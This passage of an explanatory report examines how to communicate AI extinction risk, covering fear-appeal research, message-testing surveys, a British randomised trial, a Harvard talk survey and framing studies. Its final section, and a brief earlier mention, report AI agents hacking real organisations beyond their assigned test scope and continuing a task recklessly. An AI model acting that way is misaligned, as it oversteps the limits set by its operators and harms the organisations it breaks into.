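3. If she thinks she can do something useful, she deals with the danger and orders sandbags.
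4. If she thinks she can't, she deals with her fear instead. She may decide that the council is exaggerating, or avoid reading anything else about floods.

Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this and other theories in a 2015 meta-analysis of 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals shifted a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, or about seven points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. They worked better when they told people about an effective remedy and when they asked people to do something once rather than repeatedly. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

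A headline saying that AI could kill everyone by 2030 describes about the worst threat possible but usually doesn't tell readers what they can do about it. Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* criticized the open letters of 2023 for this, saying they left people with "a generic sense of alarm". Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposals were more specific, but they were tasks for companies and governments, such as giving independent evaluators access to Anthropic's models.

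Witte's model predicts that the reader will stop reading or decide that the threat is all hype. The meta-analysis suggests instead that the headline will have less effect than it could have had, but won't make her less willing to act. Both predictions are uncertain for AI because most fear-appeal studies concern health, where people can get vaccinated or stop smoking whatever anyone else does. But her action to prevent extinction is useful only if many others join in and a government responds, so she has to believe that they will act as well as that she can.

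People act on worries about AI when they can do so on their own. In a survey of 2,055 British adults in June 2026, 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used, mostly because of privacy and security, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). But 70% thought avoiding exposure to AI altogether would be difficult or impossible. Using a chatbot less may protect someone's medical details, but it doesn't prepare a country for a loss of control over AI.

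### Starting from nearer harms

Some people who worry about extinction have concluded that campaigners should start with other subjects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that years of prominent warnings have failed to produce a mass movement. They name three psychological barriers:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** Under terror management theory, people who meet a reminder of their own death defend themselves by minimising or rejecting it.
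- **Misjudging exponential growth.** People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so forecasts of AI systems that rapidly improve themselves feel unrealistic.
- **Having no personal point of reference.** People engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which raised public concern about nuclear war even though it reminded millions of viewers that they could die. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This reasonably defends the point about personal reference, but it weakens the point about death. If people can face a film about nuclear war because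 the danger feels real to them, fear of death can't be enough to make them turn away.

Their message test is more informative. They wanted to find out what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative, so on 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least.

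Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed modestly, mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

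Unlike ordinary rating scales, this method forces people to choose between messages, but it measures only relative appeal. A message can come last because the others are better, even if it would persuade many people who heard it alone. Respondents also had to judge what would persuade them, which people often get wrong. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

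Trippenbach and colleagues found further support in Google searches. Major events such as the 2023 AI Safety Summit had little effect on searches for "AI extinction", and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose during news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had used a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly at the same time. The researchers warn that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting engagement, but the episode suggests that one family's story can lead people to look up rules for AI in general.

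### The British trial

The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a larger and stronger test. In its randomised trial, 3,467 British adults read about one of eleven harms from AI. The Lab registered its plans in advance, measured willingness to act as well as concern, and released the results in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives some of the scores on the trial's 0-to-100 index.

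| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The post doesn't explain how the researchers built the index. A top score of exactly 100 suggests they set the strongest harm at 100 and scored the others relative to it. If so, the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, or that extinction was a seventh as effective as the environment. Such an index can make small differences look large. For example, if 29% of people signed a petition after reading about the environment and 24% did so after reading about extinction, the scores could be far apart.

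More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't break this figure down by harm. If the researchers divided people equally, about 315 read about each harm. The signing rates of two groups that size would need to differ by about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The order of the harms near the top and bottom of the table is therefore more reliable than the exact distances between them.

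The British trial and the American message test agree about extinction but not about jobs, which came first in the American test and well below the environment in the British trial. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test environmental messages in the American study, so jobs had less competition. The countries also differ, and choosing a compelling message is easier than acting on it. People in the British trial raised job loss first without prompting, yet it was one of the less effective subjects for getting them to act, so a campaigner who picked a subject from opinion polls would probably have chosen badly.

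Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, while anxiety did not. People were also more likely to act when they thought a harm was happening now and when they felt concern for others. The Social Change Lab had argued in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that anger is the most obvious ingredient of a successful movement. But the researchers randomly assigned people to harms, not emotions, so it may be that people who anger easily also sign a lot of petitions, in which case making a calmer person angry wouldn't have the same effect.

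News coverage may have influenced what made people angry. The post reports that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers in the week the scandal over Grok's sexualised images peaked. Anger about extinction could have surged too if the trial had run in late September 2026. By then, people had read about actual break-ins by AI agents and could name the companies responsible, so the danger was less abstract and they had someone to be angry with. The trial is good evidence of how British people responded early in the year, but its ranking may already be out of date.

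### Why warfare made extinction more worrying

The Social Change Lab found that reading about AI-enabled warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. It also found that warfare caused the most concern of all the harms, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026). Transformer, an AI policy magazine, similarly reported in *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

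One possible reason is that a weapon helps people imagine the disaster. A reader who knows that an armed drone can kill without a human decision only has to picture many more of them, but an article saying that superintelligence could wipe out humanity may not explain how. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with short stories about AI in which a vivid account with an identifiable victim was the most compelling. That result is consistent with this explanation, but the explanation remains a guess because the Social Change Lab did not separately vary how clearly its texts described the steps leading to disaster.

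Messages about warfare may also give people the wrong idea of the danger. Many researchers who fear extinction are thinking of a system that gains power through computers and money long before it needs weapons. A campaigner who talks about drones could increase concern but leave listeners with a less accurate understanding, as with the town whose residents came to believe in a machine with a grudge. Although warfare caused the most concern, environmental harm scored highest for action.

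### Who ran the tests

Both studies came from organisations that want the public to mobilise. Two of the American study's four authors worked at the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups of people who might take action on AI risk, and another worked at Blue State, a campaign agency. In its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Social Change Lab promised advice that campaigners and funders could use immediately. Its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, which may make some readers suspicious of a trial in which the environment came first, though the advance registration gives some protection against bias.

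Neither group had an obvious reason to want messages about extinction to perform badly, since many people who campaign on AI risk care most about extinction. One possible failure listed in the proposal was that messages might work in an experiment but not mobilise anyone outside it.

Critics of AI warnings have also accepted the result. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* cites a large British study as showing that the extinction message had largely failed, and predicts a flood of messages about warfare and the environment instead. The article objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". The objection has some force, because testing which message moves people doesn't show which message is true. As Soares described, listeners may also notice when someone privately worries about extinction but talks about a data centre's water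 use because it polls well.

### Signing a petition and stopping a building

Signing a petition at the end of a survey is easy because participants are already at a screen and it takes only a few seconds. Some may also sign to please the researchers. Attending meetings for a year takes much more effort, and the meta-analysis of fear appeals suggests that repeated actions are harder to inspire than single ones.

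*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the trial with what people do outside experiments. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was dropped. Across the United States, more than 800 community groups in 49 states are organising against data centres, and in 2025 local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction.

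The post's author sees this as the trial's result repeated in real life. But a march and a petition require different amounts of effort, and the two campaigns differed in more than their subject. Residents who oppose a data centre know which council will decide, when it will meet and what result they want, and if they win, the data centre isn't built. In fear-appeal terms, they have a remedy they can carry out with their neighbours. People who marched in London were asking for something that several companies, and probably several governments, would have to agree to.

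Campaigners may therefore be wrong to conclude that talking about extinction can't get people to act. The subject may do badly partly because the people who talk about it rarely give listeners a task they can complete. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same text about extinction and asking half of them to do something specific, such as urging their MP to vote for a named bill next month. If many more people in that group acted, improving the request would matter more than choosing a different danger to talk about.

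Concern can also lead to violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk from AI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. The article suggests that a broad, organised movement would give angry people a better outlet. One case can't show whether it would, but the attack is a reason to be careful about applying the finding that anger gets people to act.

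### Does support carry over?

The case for starting with nearer harms depends on support for one cause spreading to another. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns about extinction, told Transformer that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". Trippenbach and colleagues use the environmental movement as a model, because it eventually united people who cared about air quality, wildlife or energy. They argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and clear liability, which might also help with catastrophic risks.

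British law offers a partial precedent. A coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to the death of the teenager Molly Russell, and her father campaigned publicly about what Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Parliament then passed the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content she saw, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. According to the post that gives this example, years of pressure over gun violence have produced much less in the United States. The post describes the claim that such campaigns will help govern the most advanced AI as its "least proven".

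Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects the opposite. He worries that a popular movement about everyone's concerns would drop the issue of extinction, and that popular demands, such as a ban on new data centres, often make poor policy. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whichever groups turn up. Both could be right. A movement might, as Trippenbach and colleagues themselves fear, win strict age limits for chatbots and then disband without affecting how companies test their most powerful systems.

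Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are somewhat reassuring for McCoy, but they measured worry and not whether people volunteer their time, which movements also need. Nobody has followed people who joined a campaign about data centres or children's chatbots to see whether they later became interested in the risk of extinction. That would be fairly easy, since campaign groups can survey their members each year.

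### Speaking to politicians directly

ControlAI, a campaign group, has had some success warning about extinction risk, the message that performed worst in public tests. Its team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The post argues that extinction is the wrong message for the public, but describes ControlAI's work as critical.

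The difference between the audiences fits fear-appeal theory. A member of parliament who becomes worried can ask a minister a question, propose an amendment or sign a statement that newspapers will report. ControlAI could also answer objections in person, which isn't possible in a headline. So ControlAI's results don't contradict the trial, and they don't show that telling the general public about extinction would work.

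It is also somewhat unclear how much the politicians were committing to. A politician risks more by signing a public statement than a survey participant does by signing a petition, but much less than by voting against their party. Parliament has 650 MPs and hundreds of lords, so a hundred supporters are a small minority. The government's AI bill had still stalled. There was also no comparison group, so there is no way to tell whether ControlAI would have won over more or fewer politicians by talking about children's safety.

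### What politicians and companies have done

American states had begun to prepare before September 2026, so the laws they passed cannot be a response to Coxon's resignation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents and to protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic has published a plan for complying with it. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025. In early July 2026, Illinois added the country's first requirement for annual independent audits. None of these states yet requires an independent evaluation before a company releases a model.

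Public concern doesn't automatically become law. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The post argues that this finding applies to issues few voters are watching, and that lobbyists lose influence once an issue can decide elections. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar argument for raising AI's salience. If they are right, the 6% in The Argument's poll may matter more to legislators than the 27%.

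Companies have spent heavily to influence AI regulation. A political action committee aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, although the Senate once voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on such laws from a bill.

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the risk had become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers and investors as well as the public. It was too early to know whether any of them would act. The Los Angeles Times columnist noted that by the end of the month, politicians were competing to propose limits on AI research. This looks like a response to the coverage.

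But lawmakers had other reasons to act in those weeks. The July break-ins would have alarmed some lawmakers even if newspapers had covered them quietly. Amodei and other executives were asking for a slowdown. An election was eight weeks away, and many voters were angry about data centres. These causes also affected each other. Reporters took Coxon more seriously because of the break-ins, executives had a larger audience because of Coxon, and each politician who responded gave reporters another story.

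Researchers could separate some of these causes by comparing dates. If a senator's staff drafted a bill in early August, the September coverage can't have inspired it, though it may have helped the bill attract supporters. Researchers could also ask staff what they were reading and whom they had met.

Campaign groups could run a better test of their own work. Before the next vote, a group like ControlAI could list 200 legislators it had never met, brief 100 chosen at random in the first month, and brief the rest in the second. Comparing how many in each half backed a measure at the end of the first month would show the briefings' effect. No similar test is possible for September's headlines, because all 200 legislators would already have seen them.

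## What teaching and explanation add

An hour-long talk can make people think AI is more dangerous, even if they have already heard many warnings. It is much less clear whether talks and short explanations help people understand the danger, because most studies asked how worried people were and didn't check what they had learned.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard about his book on superintelligence. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be safer than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may grasp human values better. Attendees could answer the same short survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*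 (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched.

The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

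People who had heard less about the subject tended to change their estimates more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
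| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups arrived with similar estimates, and the less familiar people left with higher ones than the more familiar. Newcomers may have had more to learn, but if the talk had simply taught them what the others already knew, the groups should have ended up closer together. Perhaps the experts knew more of the counterarguments, although only two of them changed their answer. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when hearing several surprising arguments may have made people more inclined to say they had known little.

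Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. The researchers acknowledge that people who have just spent an hour with a speaker may give the answer he hopes for, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the matched group would look easier to persuade than the whole audience. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The organisers of a future event could assign seats by lottery and also survey the people who missed out. If estimates rose more among those who got in, attending the event would be the likely cause.

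A lottery wouldn't make the audience typical, however. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The attendees' initial median estimate was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 in answer to a similar question, though that question didn't tell them to assume unimpeded development. People who choose to spend an evening hearing why AI could kill everyone are probably more willing than most to believe it. Their answers can't show how a talk would affect people who are sick of the subject and stay at home.

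A rise in the estimate also doesn't show better understanding. Suppose two people in the audience both go from 50% to 70%. One can now explain why a system with a harmless goal might resist being switched off, while the other has decided to trust someone who wrote a book on the subject. The survey would record the same change for both. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, but people can become surer of an answer without learning any reasons for it. Asking people to give the strongest argument on each side in their own words would be a better test of understanding.

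### A few minutes of reading

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to each read one of four short texts. One summarised experts' worries, one explained why AI systems can take their goals too literally, one used an analogy to explain superintelligence, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control. After spending about three minutes on the material, 79% of participants said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

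Wilson didn't measure participants' concern before they read the text. Participants had to judge how much it had changed their minds, and asking them this right after a warning suggests what the answer should be. Twenty were Wilson's friends and relatives, who may have wanted to be encouraging.

Wilson calls the effect on concern moderate, citing a Cohen's f of 0.228. But in this analysis, Cohen's f measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much any of them changed readers' minds. Those differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179). In this sample, the story raised concern most and the explanation of literal goals raised it least. If a larger study found the same, the text that explained the most about how an AI system could go wrong would have worried readers least.

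*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a stronger test by Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 aspects of AI from 0 to 4. About half, chosen at random, read only a one-sentence definition of each aspect, while the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence, for instance, explained that a system told to make as much money as possible would have a reason to stop anyone from interfering. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher among people who read the longer descriptions, a difference too small to rule out chance.

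The article slightly overstates its result when it concludes that the extra information made no difference. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3 points. The top of that range is similar to the changes Hou and colleagues found after people read about AI's dangers. Both groups had also read something about every concern, and 74% of participants said they already had at least moderate knowledge of AI. Still, if three minutes of reading really worried four people in five, 16 longer descriptions should probably have produced a clearer difference.

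People who said they knew more about AI were no more or less concerned than others. The study recorded how much people thought they knew but never tested them, so this result doesn't show that teaching is useless.

### Does understanding protect people from slanted coverage?

People who understand AI may be harder to sway with a frightening article. That would give teachers a strong case for explaining it, but the evidence is thin. Biały and colleagues call the evidence on how AI literacy affects attitudes "nuanced". Some studies in their review found that people who knew more were more willing to accept AI, while another linked literacy with greater awareness of risks, including privacy risks. In a study of self-driving cars, people who knew more about science were less worried, though this link was weaker among conservatives. None of these findings shows whether knowledge helps a reader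 resist a slanted text.

Experiments on framing come closer. In Petersen and Almor's small study, describing an AI as an agent led students to hold it more responsible only if the students had little experience with AI. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) suggests that slanted search summaries are most persuasive on subjects people know little about. But that study doesn't show that people who understand AI poorly are especially easy to frighten, because someone can be unfamiliar with a subject and still understand AI well, and the summaries stressed benefits as well as harms.

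A little knowledge may make people easier to influence. In Lecheler and colleagues' experiment, repetition had its most lasting effect on people with moderate political knowledge. If the same holds for news about AI, a single lesson could make people more receptive to later headlines.

Researchers could test this by teaching 1,000 people how companies build and test AI agents, and another 1,000 about something unrelated. A week later, half of each group would read an alarming account of a break-in, and the other half would read a neutral account of the same facts. If teaching protects people, the two accounts should lead to more similar judgements in the first group than in the second. The delay matters because understanding and attitudes can change at different speeds. Biały and colleagues describe a study of medical AI in which explaining a particular diagnosis raised trust immediately.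 Explaining how the system worked in general didn't, but it improved understanding in the long term. A trust questionnaire given right after the explanation would have missed that improvement.

### Teaching that people are behind AI

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), released in May by an American think tank that studies communication, is mainly about bias and injustice. It recommends that people who explain AI to the public do the following:

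- Define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data.
- After that, add that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are.
- Describe the people who choose the data, design and test the system, and use the results.
- Say that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" the biases of society, and connect this to who holds power.
- Give real examples of harm, such as in policing or health insurance, and appeal to justice.

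The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews, focus groups and three survey experiments, which involved 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. In the experiments, some people read a short message and others read nothing. Two messages about the people behind AI reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.4% and 6.2%, but only one of these reductions was statistically significant by the usual standard. Messages using the "echo" metaphor had to mention power as well to clearly help people see that AI can cause harm.

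These experiments came closer to measuring understanding than the Harvard survey did. But people read in the messages that AI "doesn't work without the people who design, test, and use it", and then answered questions about whether AI needed human input. The results show that some people accepted what they had just read, but not that they could apply it to a news story a month later. The spread of AI agents has also made the right answer to those questions less clear.

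The FrameWorks Institute wants to make fears about human extinction less prominent because it thinks they stop people from seeing what they can control. In its research, people who had said AI might take over seemed reassured to learn that it wasn't conscious. That is a poor reason to feel reassured, since OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face whether or not they were conscious. The explanation at Harvard made people more afraid and this one made them less afraid, but neither change shows that they understood AI better.

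A teacher can use the sound part of this advice without taking a side on extinction. People do build AI systems, choose what to test and decide when to release them, but experts dispute whether people will always be able to control those systems.

Another approach is to show risks and benefits together. Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024), in *Atlas of AI Risks*, built an interactive map of 138 uses of facial recognition, with the risks and benefits of each and ways to reduce the risks. They first asked 40 people to come up with uses, risks and benefits, and the group thought of 18 risks but only eight benefits. In a later test with 140 people, the map gave a more balanced picture than an existing display of AI incidents. Balance would be harder to achieve for extinction, because there are no past cases to map.

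### Who should do the explaining?

A communications specialist who has worked on climate change has proposed an AI equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British charity. Climate Outreach surveyed 10,385 people, divided the public into seven groups by their values, and studied what mattered to each group and whom it trusted. It shares the results for free and trains people to use them. The AI version would combine the seven groups with existing survey data on British attitudes to AI, then train doctors, scientists, religious leaders and others to talk to sceptical adults who wouldn't look for information themselves.

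In an experiment on AI and the environment, Brodeur and colleagues found that it made little difference whether a message came from a scientist or a journalist, which is some reason to doubt that the messenger matters much. But a job title attached to an online text is a weak substitute for a family doctor who can answer questions. In Engagious' focus groups, warnings from AI executives worked better on liberals than on conservatives, so the messenger may matter more when people already have opinions about that person.

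Deciding what the trained messengers should say is the bigger difficulty. Climate educators can start from broad scientific agreement that people are warming the planet, but AI experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. The FrameWorks Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would write almost opposite lessons. A neutral organisation could still teach what happened in a particular incident and which parts are uncertain, and journalists could do the same when they report one.

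### Rewriting a "rogue AI" headline

Take an invented headline about the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026: "AI goes rogue and hacks three organisations". A more informative version would be "Anthropic's AI hacks three organisations after error connects test to internet". The article could then begin:

Anthropic told three versions of its Claude model to attack simulated targets as a test of their hacking skills. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic inferred from their behaviour that they had pursued their task recklessly but had not tried to hide what they did.

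| Change | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Name the company that ran the system | One more word in the headline | Indirect, from the FrameWorks Institute's messages about the people behind AI |
| State what it told the models to do | A sentence of 17 words, and a less mysterious story | Indirect, from Carro and Lagnado's hacking stories |
| State which safeguard failed | Six more words in the headline | Accuracy alone |
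| Replace "goes rogue and hacks" with "hacks" | Saves three words but loses drama | Accuracy alone, since experiments found little immediate effect of such wording |
| Separate what the models did from why | Two sentences, 29 words in all | Accuracy alone |

Naming Anthropic lets readers know which company should explain what happened. A longer article should also say who made the configuration error, but preferably not in the headline. The FrameWorks Institute found that people tend to blame individual "bad actors" for harm from AI and overlook companies, so a headline about one careless engineer might draw attention away from how Anthropic ran its tests.

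The instructions matter because the models were hacking on request. People who read Carro and Lagnado's stories blamed an AI system less when its user ordered the hacking than when it chose to hack by itself. Readers might react similarly here, though Anthropic had asked for an attack on simulated targets, not real organisations.

The failed safeguard takes up the most space in the headline, but readers learn from it what the company needs to fix. The word "error" can make the whole incident sound like an ordinary computer fault, so the new headline keeps the AI as the subject of "hacks". Writing only that "an error exposed three organisations" would hide the models' part in the break-ins, which would be as misleading as leaving out Anthropic's part.

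"Rogue" is partly accurate, because nobody at Anthropic wanted the models to attack real organisations. But it suggests a rebellion, while Anthropic's account describes models that carried on with an assigned task when they should have stopped. "Recklessly" also describes the models in human terms, but it is worth keeping because it was Anthropic's conclusion and the article says so.

An editor short of space would probably cut the two sentences about motive first. The cut does little harm if the rest of the article doesn't imply a motive, such as a wish to escape.

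The new headline might attract fewer readers. Drew Spartz's video drew a large audience only after its title mentioned murder, and an article can't teach people who don't open it. But the story of software that was supposed to attack a simulation and broke into real organisations is strange enough to interest readers without the word "rogue". A newspaper could test this by showing each headline to a random half of its website's visitors. It could count how many opened the article, then ask a random sample from each half, including people who had read only the headline, who ran the system and what went wrong.
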